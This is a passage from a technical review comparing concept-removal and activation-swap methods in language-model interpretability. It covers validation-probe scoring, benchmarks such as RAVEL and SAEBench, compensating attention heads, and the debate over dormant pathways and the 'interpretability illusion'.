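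Canby and colleagues judged the edits with validation probes, which play no part in the editing. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes used for editing, a separate 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. The subject's grammatical number is correlated with the other noun's in ordinary text, so a probe for one could partly detect the other. They therefore subsampled the validation data until the two were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the edits because researchers can't always remove it in practice. In BERT's final layer, the validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

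Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target. Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's probabilities for singular and plural after the edit, $P^*$ the probabilities that a perfect edit would produce, and $\delta$ the total variation distance, which for two values is the difference in the probability of "plural". For an edit that sets a new value, $P^*$ puts all the probability on that value, and

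$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

For a removal, $P^*$ is an even split over the $k$ possible values, and

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

The extra factor ensures that the worst possible removal scores 0. Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit. If the edit was meant to make the activation plural, its completeness is 0.9. If it was meant to remove grammatical number, the probability is 0.4 away from an even split, so its completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

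Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the other property:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})$$

where the two distributions are the validation probe's probabilities for the other noun after and before the edit, and $m$ is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two averages, $2CS/(C+S)$. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability near 0.

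### Scores in BERT

Each method has a setting that controls its strength, and stronger edits are generally more complete but less selective. The table gives the scores in the final layer at each method's most reliable setting. RLACE, a removal method, finds the directions to delete by training a linear probe and an eraser against each other. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack train a small neural network as a probe, then shift the activation within a fixed limit until that probe predicts the other number.

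| Edit | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets the other value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets the other value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets the other value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | sets the other value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

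The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because they use the same classifiers and differ only in the edit. INLP is slightly more selective, so its lower reliability is due entirely to lower completeness. A completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave an average probability of about 0.83 to whichever grammatical number it favoured.

The ranking depends on the layer. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly near the output, where the final step can only use linear information. If so, evidence that a model encodes concepts linearly in its last layer may not apply to its middle layers.

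They also fed the edited final-layer activations back into BERT, which had chosen the right verb 98.6% of the time before any edit. More reliable edits generally reduced accuracy more, and AlterRep reduced it by almost 100 points at most settings. This is partly because perfectly switching the number takes accuracy to 0%, while perfectly removing it takes accuracy only to about 50%. Comparing settings of a single method gives better evidence, and INLP's more reliable settings did have larger effects. The nonlinear methods matched AlterRep's effect only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity much lower. The drop in accuracy therefore seems more closely related to completeness than to overall reliability.

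### Does removal have a natural target?

Canby and colleagues attribute the low completeness of removal to the fact that no sentence matches its result. Changing the subject's number in "the boy with the keys" gives "the boys with the keys", but no English noun has its number "nullified". On this view, the problem lies in the idea of removal, so a better removal method wouldn't fix it.

The explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Some English sentences leave the number open, such as "The sheep ___ in the field", where both "is" and "are" fit. The activations from such sentences might show what BERT computes without a clear number, or BERT might represent the subject as singular or plural anyway. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because its data label every subject as singular or plural.

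Researchers can also define a target for removal without a matching sentence. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) requires that the edited activation contain no information about the concept and keep everything else. An edit that meets both requirements must send an activation and its counterparts under the concept's other values to the same point. A researcher can then change the concept's value by moving the activation to that shared point, which removes the concept, and from there to a counterpart.

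This definition doesn't say where the shared point should be. In the earlier invented example, plural subjects have a coordinate of 8 and singular subjects have 2. Moving every subject to 5 or every subject to 8 erases number, because a newly trained probe couldn't recover it in either case. But if every subject is at 8, a frozen validation probe would classify them all as plural, giving a completeness of 0, and a frozen language model would presumably always write "are". Canby and colleagues ask for an even split because the model can't retrain itself on the edited activations, so the edit itself has to make singular and plural equally likely. This requirement is stricter than erasing the information, and a method can satisfy one without the other.

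### A concept that can be absent

If removal's only problem were the lack of a natural target, it should do better on concepts that a text can lack. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that estimate how much a concept influences a model's prediction, includes such a concept.

The researchers wrote a small causal model for each of three tasks: detecting a disease from a forum post, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. In the disease task, the disease determines the symptoms, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a post from the symptoms, an invented author and a template based on real posts. To create a structural counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, carry the change through the causal model, and have GPT-4o rewrite the post with the same author and template and no randomness. The difference between a tested model's predictions on the two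 posts is the reference effect. Each explanation method gets two scores. Error distance measures how far its estimate is from the reference effect (0 is perfect). Order-faithfulness measures how often the method correctly ranks the effects of two changes (1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5).

Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on the disease task, because only there does erasing a concept have a clear meaning, namely that the patient doesn't have the symptom. The results on that task were:

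| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar post with the changed symptom | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Ask a language model to rewrite the post | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE ordered the effects no better than chance. Its figures leave out GPT-4o, whose activations aren't public, so the averages being compared don't cover quite the same models. LEACE did somewhat better at the coarser task of ranking symptoms by overall importance, identifying two of the top three for one model.

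Choosing a concept that can be absent therefore didn't make removal work, but the test doesn't refute the explanation. LEACE puts the activations somewhere between present and absent instead of setting the symptom to "absent". It probably also removes traces of other symptoms, because one disease causes several at once.

### Can a probe judge an edited activation?

Canby and colleagues also note that their validation probes were trained only on ordinary activations, so the probes may judge unfamiliar ones badly. They attribute this to every sentence having grammatical number. If the probes make confident predictions about unfamiliar activations, INLP may have removed number successfully and still received a low score.

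Completeness can be low even when the probe's answer reveals nothing about the original subject, because the score falls as the probe becomes more confident in either value. If an edit made the probe give "singular" a probability of 0.83 for every sentence, completeness would be about 0.33. A probe falling back on base rates can't explain the whole shortfall, however. About 70% of the subjects were singular, and a probe that always returned that rate would give a completeness of 0.6.

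The evidence is mixed. RLACE had similar effects on BERT's accuracy at settings where its completeness differed, which suggests that the probe's predictions don't always match BERT's behaviour. AlterRep scored best at a strength of $\alpha = 0.1$. If $\alpha$ works as in the original method, the edited coordinates were only a tenth of their usual size, yet the probe still predicted the new grammatical number with complete certainty. A probe that sensitive could give a confident answer based on a faint leftover trace or an accidental shift.

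The probe for the other noun changed its answers relatively little on the same INLP-edited activations, so the edit can't have made them unreadable in general. The two removal methods scored higher on completeness when the validation probes were linear than when they were neural networks. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to information that only a nonlinear probe can read, which would mean that some information about grammatical number survived the edits.

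Edits that set another value also produce unfamiliar activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose all the activations of one class lie inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain why removal scores so much lower. A newly trained probe would show whether information about number survived the removal.

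### Other models and properties

Canby and colleagues tested one model from 2018 on one task, with two properties that each had two values, and edited only the activation at the blank. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the very small Pythia-70M. On the same Wikipedia corpus, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in Llama and 0.49 in Pythia. Completeness was high in both (0.95 and 1.00), but selectivity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.32 in Pythia.

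Their own method, HDMI, needs no probe. It pushes the final activation in the direction that raises the score of the desired verb and lowers that of the original one. Its reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia. But an edit built from the two verbs' scores changes the model's choice of verb directly, so its success is little evidence of whether the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb. Khorasani and colleagues tested no removal method, so the central comparison with INLP remains untested in newer models.

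### Damage to correlated information

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* makes the main case that removal causes collateral damage, because probes give weight to features other than the concept. They do so for a geometric reason, which a small invented example shows. Let $n$ encode the subject's number and $e$ the number of another noun, and take four sentences:

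| Subject | $n$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| plural | 1 | 1 |
| plural | 3 | −1 |
| singular | −1 | −1 |
| singular | −3 | 1 |

Across the four sentences, $e$ is useless for telling singular from plural, and $n$ alone classifies every sentence correctly. Yet a probe that maximizes the gap between the classes weights $n$ and $e$ equally, because $e$ agrees with the label for the sentences nearest the boundary. Using $n$ alone, those sentences lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Using $n + e$, all four lie at a distance of 1.41.

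INLP then deletes the direction of $n + e$, which changes the coordinate that held $e$ to $(e - n)/2$. A later step that used this coordinate to read only the other noun now also responds to the subject's number. The paper proves that further rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the whole activation to zero.

Its experiments used classifiers that had never relied on the concept, because the researchers trained each one on data where the concept had a single value. They then ran INLP to remove the concept and kept the classifier frozen. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, this classifier ended up guessing at random. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy. Someone using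 amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all of them used the concept. Stopping INLP early didn't reliably help. In a synthetic task, a classifier that INLP had only partly damaged was more sensitive to the unwanted concept than before.

Canby and colleagues reply that researchers had shown these problems only for linear removal, and that the most serious ones generally don't affect edits that set the concept to another value. They add that earlier studies tested whether a model could learn to use the concept again after fine-tuning, when the relevant question is what a frozen model does. This last objection doesn't apply to the experiments just described, which kept the classifier frozen.

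Their own scores support the reply only in part. The removal methods were much less complete, but the criticism concerns damage to other information. Selectivity measures that damage, and the removal methods had the highest selectivity. AlterRep takes its directions from INLP's classifiers, so any weight those classifiers put on correlated features also affects its edits. Its selectivity of 0.32 in Pythia shows that the damage can be severe. Imperfect directions are therefore a problem for both kinds of edit.

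### Judging a swap by the model's answers

Researchers can test a swap by checking the model's answers, without a validation probe. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from entities with several attributes each, such as cities with a country, a language and a continent. If a swap copies the part of the activations thought to encode the continent from a run on "Tokyo", the model's answer to "Paris is in the continent of" should change to "Asia", while its answer to "People in Paris speak" should still be "French".

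The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. They correspond to completeness and selectivity, except that the model's output replaces the probe. The Disentangle score is their plain average. On Llama2-7B, an older Meta model, the scores for entities that the methods had not seen in training were:

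| Method for choosing what to swap | Disentangle score |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% |
| Subspace from a removal method | 48.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% |
| DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% |

Huang and colleagues test on questions that the model already answers correctly, so an edit that does nothing gets an Iso score of 100% and a Cause score near 0, which average about 50%. The removal subspace therefore did no better than no edit. Canby and colleagues' reliability score uses a harmonic mean, which would be near 0 for an edit that does nothing.

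Ordinary DAS trains only on the targeted attribute, and swapping the continent subspace it found also changed the answer about the time zone in 62% of cases. Training against such side effects reduced them, but no method could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating these pairs, which suggests that the model stores them together. A low Iso score can therefore result from how the model represents attributes, as well as from a badly chosen subspace.

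### Right answers by the wrong route

A swap can also pass RAVEL's tests while working through a route that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by adding such routes to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added routes are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but they can switch on when an edit pushes later activations outside their usual range. Rerunning each edit with the routes turned off shows whether its success depended on them. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

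When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, it readily exploited the hidden pathways. For the types of pathway that push individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly through the pathways. Measuring how far the edited activations lay from ordinary ones did not help identify these successes. On that task, the nearest-neighbour and local measures did worse than guessing, because swaps that worked through the hidden pathways tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones.

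A better test can be applied further along in the network. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well for separating edits that succeeded through the wrong pathway from genuine successes when that pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It worked much less well when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

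The planted pathways show what DAS can do when such pathways exist, and the experiments on unaltered models give some idea of how common they are. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful agreement swaps did when the researchers barred DAS from the main directions at the last word. The true rate in ordinary use remains uncertain, because that restriction is artificial and the test would miss pathways made of unusual combinations of in-range neurons.

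### Benchmarks that include both kinds of edit

More recent benchmarks rarely score removals and swaps on one scale. *MIB* (2025) and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) use only swaps to rank methods for locating a concept, and the shared task's score is the share of swaps that produce the expected output. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) evaluates erasure and steering on the same BERT and GPT-2 activations, but with separate measures for each. It trains its classifiers on the erased activations, which avoids testing probes on activations unlike those they were trained on.

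SAEBench, a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, contains both kinds of test. Two of its metrics measure how deleting autoencoder features affects a probe, and a third is adapted from RAVEL. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits these metrics by repeating each test with different random seeds, tracking the scores as autoencoders train, and using synthetic data where the correct features are known.

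Both deletion metrics failed. When the tests deleted 500 features, their scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. At large numbers of deleted features, one of them was negatively correlated with true quality. RAVEL's combined score was stable, at 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five runs, though its Cause score varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model, so the audit shows that the score is repeatable but not that it is right. The audit also doesn't show that the kind of edit explains the difference, since the deletion metrics rely on a probe's output and RAVEL relies on the model's own answers.

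## Experiments where the two tests disagree

Researchers who run both tests at the same place in the same model often get different answers. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures this difference in a pretrained model. In each of five instances, a search found a set of components where copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one restored the right answer. The effect of this copying differed from the effect of setting the same components to zero in the clean run by at least 0.224 in all five instances and by as much as 0.852. These are absolute differences, so they don't show which edit had the larger effect.

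Khemais's theorem predicts such gaps even when both edits work as intended. They are hardest to interpret when a swap changes the model's answer but removal doesn't, because the first result suggests that the model uses the concept and the second suggests that it doesn't. The removal may have failed, another part of the model may have compensated for the missing concept, or the swap may have changed the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

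### Removal that leaves the concept in place

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how erasing a concept can fail without the researcher noticing. The experiments use three tasks that require a model to keep track of something as it reads. In Parity, it reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reads brackets and reports how deeply they are nested, up to a depth of 10. In $S_3$, it reads a sequence of shuffles of three objects and reports which of the six possible orders they end up in.

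Jiang trained four-layer models with 128 numbers per activation on these tasks. Some were transformers, and others were recurrent networks or Mamba models, which carry a running state from one position to the next instead of using attention. Jiang also fine-tuned small pretrained models, mainly Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Every experiment was run with four random seeds.

In each layer, Jiang trained a linear probe, deleted the direction of its weights while the model ran, and measured

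$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{edited accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

A drop of 1 means the model does no better than guessing. On Parity and $S_3$, deleting the direction caused a drop of between 0% and 4.9% in the small models. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the drop on Parity was 0.02% at the layer where the probe was most accurate. A researcher would normally conclude that the model doesn't use the running parity it stores there.

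Patching suggested the opposite. Jiang copied the activation at one position of Mamba's second-to-last layer from a clean run into a run on a different string. This recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs in the right answer's score, and 98.4% on Dyck.

To find out what the deletion had removed, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. Across 15 combinations of task and model with four seeds each, 58 of the 60 retrained probes came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. In the first layer of the small transformer on Dyck, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In the last layer of the small Mamba on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. A probe for eleven nesting depths uses ten directions, and a new probe still succeeded after Jiang deleted all ten.

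Jiang explains this with an activation that holds the same value twice, like the two-copy model in the theory section. The deletion removes only the copy that the probe read, so a new probe can read the other. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the deleted copy and stays the same if they read the other one.

The refit check therefore also weakens the conclusions people draw from large drops in accuracy. On Dyck, deleting the probe's direction reduced the small transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read depth perfectly. That drop is some evidence that the model reads depth from the deleted direction, but it doesn't show what the model would do without any access to depth.

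### What happens after fuller removal

To remove more of the concept, Jiang used INLP, with a limit of 100 directions in the small models and 256 in the pretrained ones. Each removal had a control that deleted the same number of random directions. In nine of the ten combinations of small model and task on Parity and $S_3$, the relative drop was now between 0.78 and 0.98, and the random control cost at most 0.039. The pretrained models gave these averages over four seeds:

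| Model and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy, before and after | Drop | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 | 0.981, 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 | 0.980, 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 256 | 0.985, 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 256 | 0.987, 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Chance is 0.5 for Parity and about 0.09 for Dyck. On Parity, activations that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the performance on the task.

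The removal in the pretrained models was still incomplete. Probe accuracy fell to chance within 256 directions in only 4 of the 16 runs, and on Dyck a new probe still had over 40% accuracy. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete removal. This isn't safe, because INLP's later rounds also delete unrelated information, as the repetition of amnesic probing showed. The random control matches only the number of directions. For single directions, Jiang also used controls that matched the amount of variance deleted, and these caused drops of at most 0.004, but the larger removals had no such control.

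Results also varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for Pythia on Parity was 0.35 around a mean of 0.71, and for the small Mamba it was 0.40 around a mean of 0.46. In one seed of the small Mamba, 23 deletions brought a new probe's accuracy down to 0.514, practically chance, but the model's accuracy didn't drop. This was the only run in the small models where a complete removal was harmless. It happened in the last of the four layers, so no later layer could have rebuilt the parity. The normalisation step before the output isn't linear, so it may have let the model use information that a linear probe can't detect.

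The comparison with patching is also uneven. The patch copied all 768 numbers of an activation with one layer left to run, so it was almost certain to transfer the answer, while the first removal deleted only one direction. Jiang didn't run the fairer comparison, which would swap and remove the same subspace. The experiment shows convincingly that deleting a single direction is a poor test of necessity, but it is weaker evidence of how often swaps and thorough removals disagree.

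Some of the zeros came from how the probes were fitted or which layer was chosen. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to the same spread before fitting a probe, then convert the weights back, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In the fine-tuned Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it removed almost nothing and the 0.02% drop was uninformative. On Dyck, probes reached perfect accuracy in several layers, so random variation decided which one counted as "best". For the small Mamba, that choice determined whether the drop was between 0.12 and 0.14 or exactly 0.

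Even without ties, the layer where a probe is most accurate can be the wrong place to test. In Mamba-130M on Dyck, the probe was most accurate in the last layer (99.0%), but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.67%. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. All the pretrained models showed this gap on Dyck.

### Other components compensate

A removal can also succeed completely but do little harm because another part of the model compensates. For example, in the Mary and John task, the right completion is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the last position. If a researcher deletes these heads, others called backup name movers start copying the name instead.

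Backups are hard to find by deleting heads one at a time from an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of the model's 144 heads, leaving out the three main name movers, and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. When it ranked heads by the damage from deleting each one alone, a backup outranked a randomly chosen head from the rest 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. It then deleted the three name movers first and ranked each remaining head by how much more damage its deletion now did, which raised the figure to 94%.

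*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that deleting a whole attention layer in a model that was recalling facts caused another attention layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would give it an obvious reason to learn spare copies. The paper also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever word is currently most likely, which suggests another way for a deletion to look harmless.

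Suppose the name movers add 3 to the model's preference for "Mary", a later head subtracts half of whatever the name movers add, and everything else adds 2. The preference is 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5. Deleting the name movers also leaves the later head with nothing to subtract, so the preference drops by only 1.5, to 2. A researcher who expected a drop of 3 might conclude that a backup component had made up for half the loss, although no component changed its function.

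*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair works this way. On the Mary and John task, all seven heads that fit its account were counterweights, heads that already oppose the name movers in the unedited model. The paper treats a deletion as a dose, whose size depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the original, such as zero or the average over a dataset. It contrasts this with earlier work that looked for compensating parts only after a deletion. Other explanations for the effect include the normalisation steps, which rescale whatever remains after a deletion.

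Both mechanisms seem to operate in Pythia-410M. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copied words suppressed less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost vanished. The backup heads didn't respond when the retrieval heads' direct contribution was hidden only from selected later heads, so losing that direct input isn't enough to trigger them.

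A counterweight makes both removal and swapping look weaker, while a backup can make the two tests disagree. In the invented example, a swap that made the name movers favor "John" with equal strength would change their contribution from +3 to −3, and the later head would halve the effect from 6 to 3, just as it halved the effect of the deletion. A backup that switches on when the name movers are inactive would respond to the deletion but not to the swap, which leaves them active. The swap would then work and removal would look harmless, even though both edits did exactly what the researcher intended.

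These experiments deleted heads or layers, not concepts. Erasing a concept from the residual stream after the last head that writes it avoids this problem at that word position. But later heads may still read the concept from other positions and write it back, as probably happened in the astronomy model that recovered the erased galaxy property within one attention step.

### Features that matter only together

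A removal can also be too narrow, even when it deletes many pieces at once. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the last word of Mary and John sentences, using 16 different names. For every name, at least one of the autoencoder's 1,024 features was strongly active when that name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the repeated name. These features look like the model's record of which name to write.

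Patching made the model appear to rely on this record more than removal did. Copying the output of a single attention head, one of the known name movers, from a clean run into a corrupted one recovered the entire gap between the runs. Deleting one name's feature lowered the model's preference for that name, normally about 3.7, by 0.67 on average and barely affected other names. Deleting the 15 most selective features together lowered the average preference from 3.71 to 3.33 and left 98.4% of answers correct.

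Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to do the task and that the features contribute without being necessary. That is plausible, since other experiments had already found backup heads in this model. But the removal may have been incomplete, because Munigety didn't train a new probe to check whether the name was still readable. The 15 features accounted for only 30.7% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for all the autoencoder's features, so the name could easily have survived in the rest.

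The size of the drop also suggests that the 15 features didn't cover the task evenly. Deleting all of them reduced the average preference by 0.38, less than the 0.67 that a single feature contributed on sentences with its own name. Accuracy is a coarse measure here too. It was 98.4% after both the first and the fifteenth deletions, which is what one wrong answer in 64 sentences would give.

Choosing features by how selective they are may also have made the removal less effective. Among the ten features that Munigety examined most closely, deleting the more selective ones tended to have less effect (a correlation of −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the repeated name, yet deleting it caused a drop of 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and deleting it caused a drop of 1.16.

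In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) illustrates the point about narrow removals with single units. Oskin built a 125-million-parameter transformer in which some hidden units explicitly compute either "$A$ and $B$" or "$A$ and not $B$" from two inputs, $A$ and $B$. One unit in the first layer separates common function words, such as "the", from content words. Deleting that unit's output changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001. Reversing its $B$ input, which is closer to a swap than to a deletion, had equally little effect. Removal and reversal agree here, and both would suggest that the model ignores the distinction.

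Oskin then took the layer's whole output and deleted the direction that separates function words from content words, which removes the distinction from every unit that writes it there. This increased the loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction of the same length. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The increase in loss was also 1.6 times as large at function words as at other words, and 4.2 times as large at sentence boundaries.

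These ratios call for caution because a random direction usually accounts for very little of the activation. The architecture is also unusual, and Oskin didn't swap the direction's value between two texts. Still, the result shows that deleting or reversing one carrier at a time can miss a distinction that the model uses.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

So far the swap or patch has been right and the removal misleading. The mistake can also lie with the swap. Makelov and colleagues describe a small network that simply outputs its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and combines them:

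$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant.

Suppose the base run has $x = 1$ and the source run has $x = -1$. Copying $h_1$ alone from the source run doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on $h_1$. Copying $h_2$ alone doesn't either, because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. But swapping along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the base activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, -1, 1)$. The output becomes $-2 + 1 = -1$, the same as in the source run. This happens because $h_1$ differs between the runs and $h_2$ affects the output, even though $h_3$, which actually carries $x$ to the output, keeps its base value.

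Removing the same direction doesn't expose the problem. If the average input is 0, removal changes the activation to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and the output to 0, so the network seems to need the direction. The problem shows up only when the researcher edits $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, the larger unit that contains the direction. Copying or deleting both leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The model keeps a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and uses it to decide which name to copy. They compared pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, and used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this signal. They searched at the last word, both in the hidden neurons of the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual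 stream after that layer. The model's normal preference for the right name averages 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. The table shows how much of this preference each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference left on average, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the patch copies | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
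| One learned direction in them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity never reach the rest of the model. About half of the learned direction lay in those dimensions, and removing that half eliminated most of the effect. Removing the corresponding part of the residual-stream direction reduced its effect only slightly. That direction also closely resembled one the researchers had computed from the name movers' attention.

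The effect hardly depends on the MLP's own weights. When the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers and trained a new direction, the effect was even stronger. They argue that such directions should exist in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also found the same effect when they edited a 100-dimensional subspace. They recommend searching for concepts in the residual stream, where every earlier component's contribution at that position has to pass through the edited activation.

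"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" tests factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For a pair of facts, it trains a direction in an MLP layer's activations, then copies the component along that direction from one fact's prompt to the other's. This often changed the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. But the effect vanished when the patch used only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, and copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

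### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the group behind DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such directions are common, but they reject the label. They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good representation can lie partly in ignored dimensions.

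To show this, they apply the test to $h_3$, the direction in the toy network that carries the signal. This direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, but only its component $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ affects the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along $h_3$ gives an output of 5, while patching with the shortened vector gives 1.8. The test would therefore classify the correct direction as an illusion.

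This argument depends on a scaling choice. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, but $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. Stretching it to length one gives an output of 5 again, so $h_3$ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the formula gives the opposite result. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish directions in the toy network, because $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes as well. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and the part of any direction that matters points along it. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions can affect the output, so the test can distinguish directions.

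Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. In the MLP, the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as failing to find the signal. Interchange intervention accuracy in their own work is around 85%. They also point out that an edit can remove a large share of the preference while barely changing the model's probabilities. If an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone, but the answer is the same.

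GPT-2's normal odds on this task are about 33 to 1, so that example doesn't describe it. Losing 46.7% of the preference lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change in confidence. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to this model's answer, and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair of facts and never tested on others. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stores facts. This is a fair objection to the idea that the direction represents a fact, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion that swaps can succeed in places that don't store one.

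Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree that the MLP carries little of the signal, but they disagree about what to call a direction that has some effect when edited. A pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs is not evidence that the model relies on a concept at that place. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that DAS will use such a pathway if one is available, so a DAS edit that flips the answer in most cases may still be using one.

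### Removal hurts and a swap does nothing

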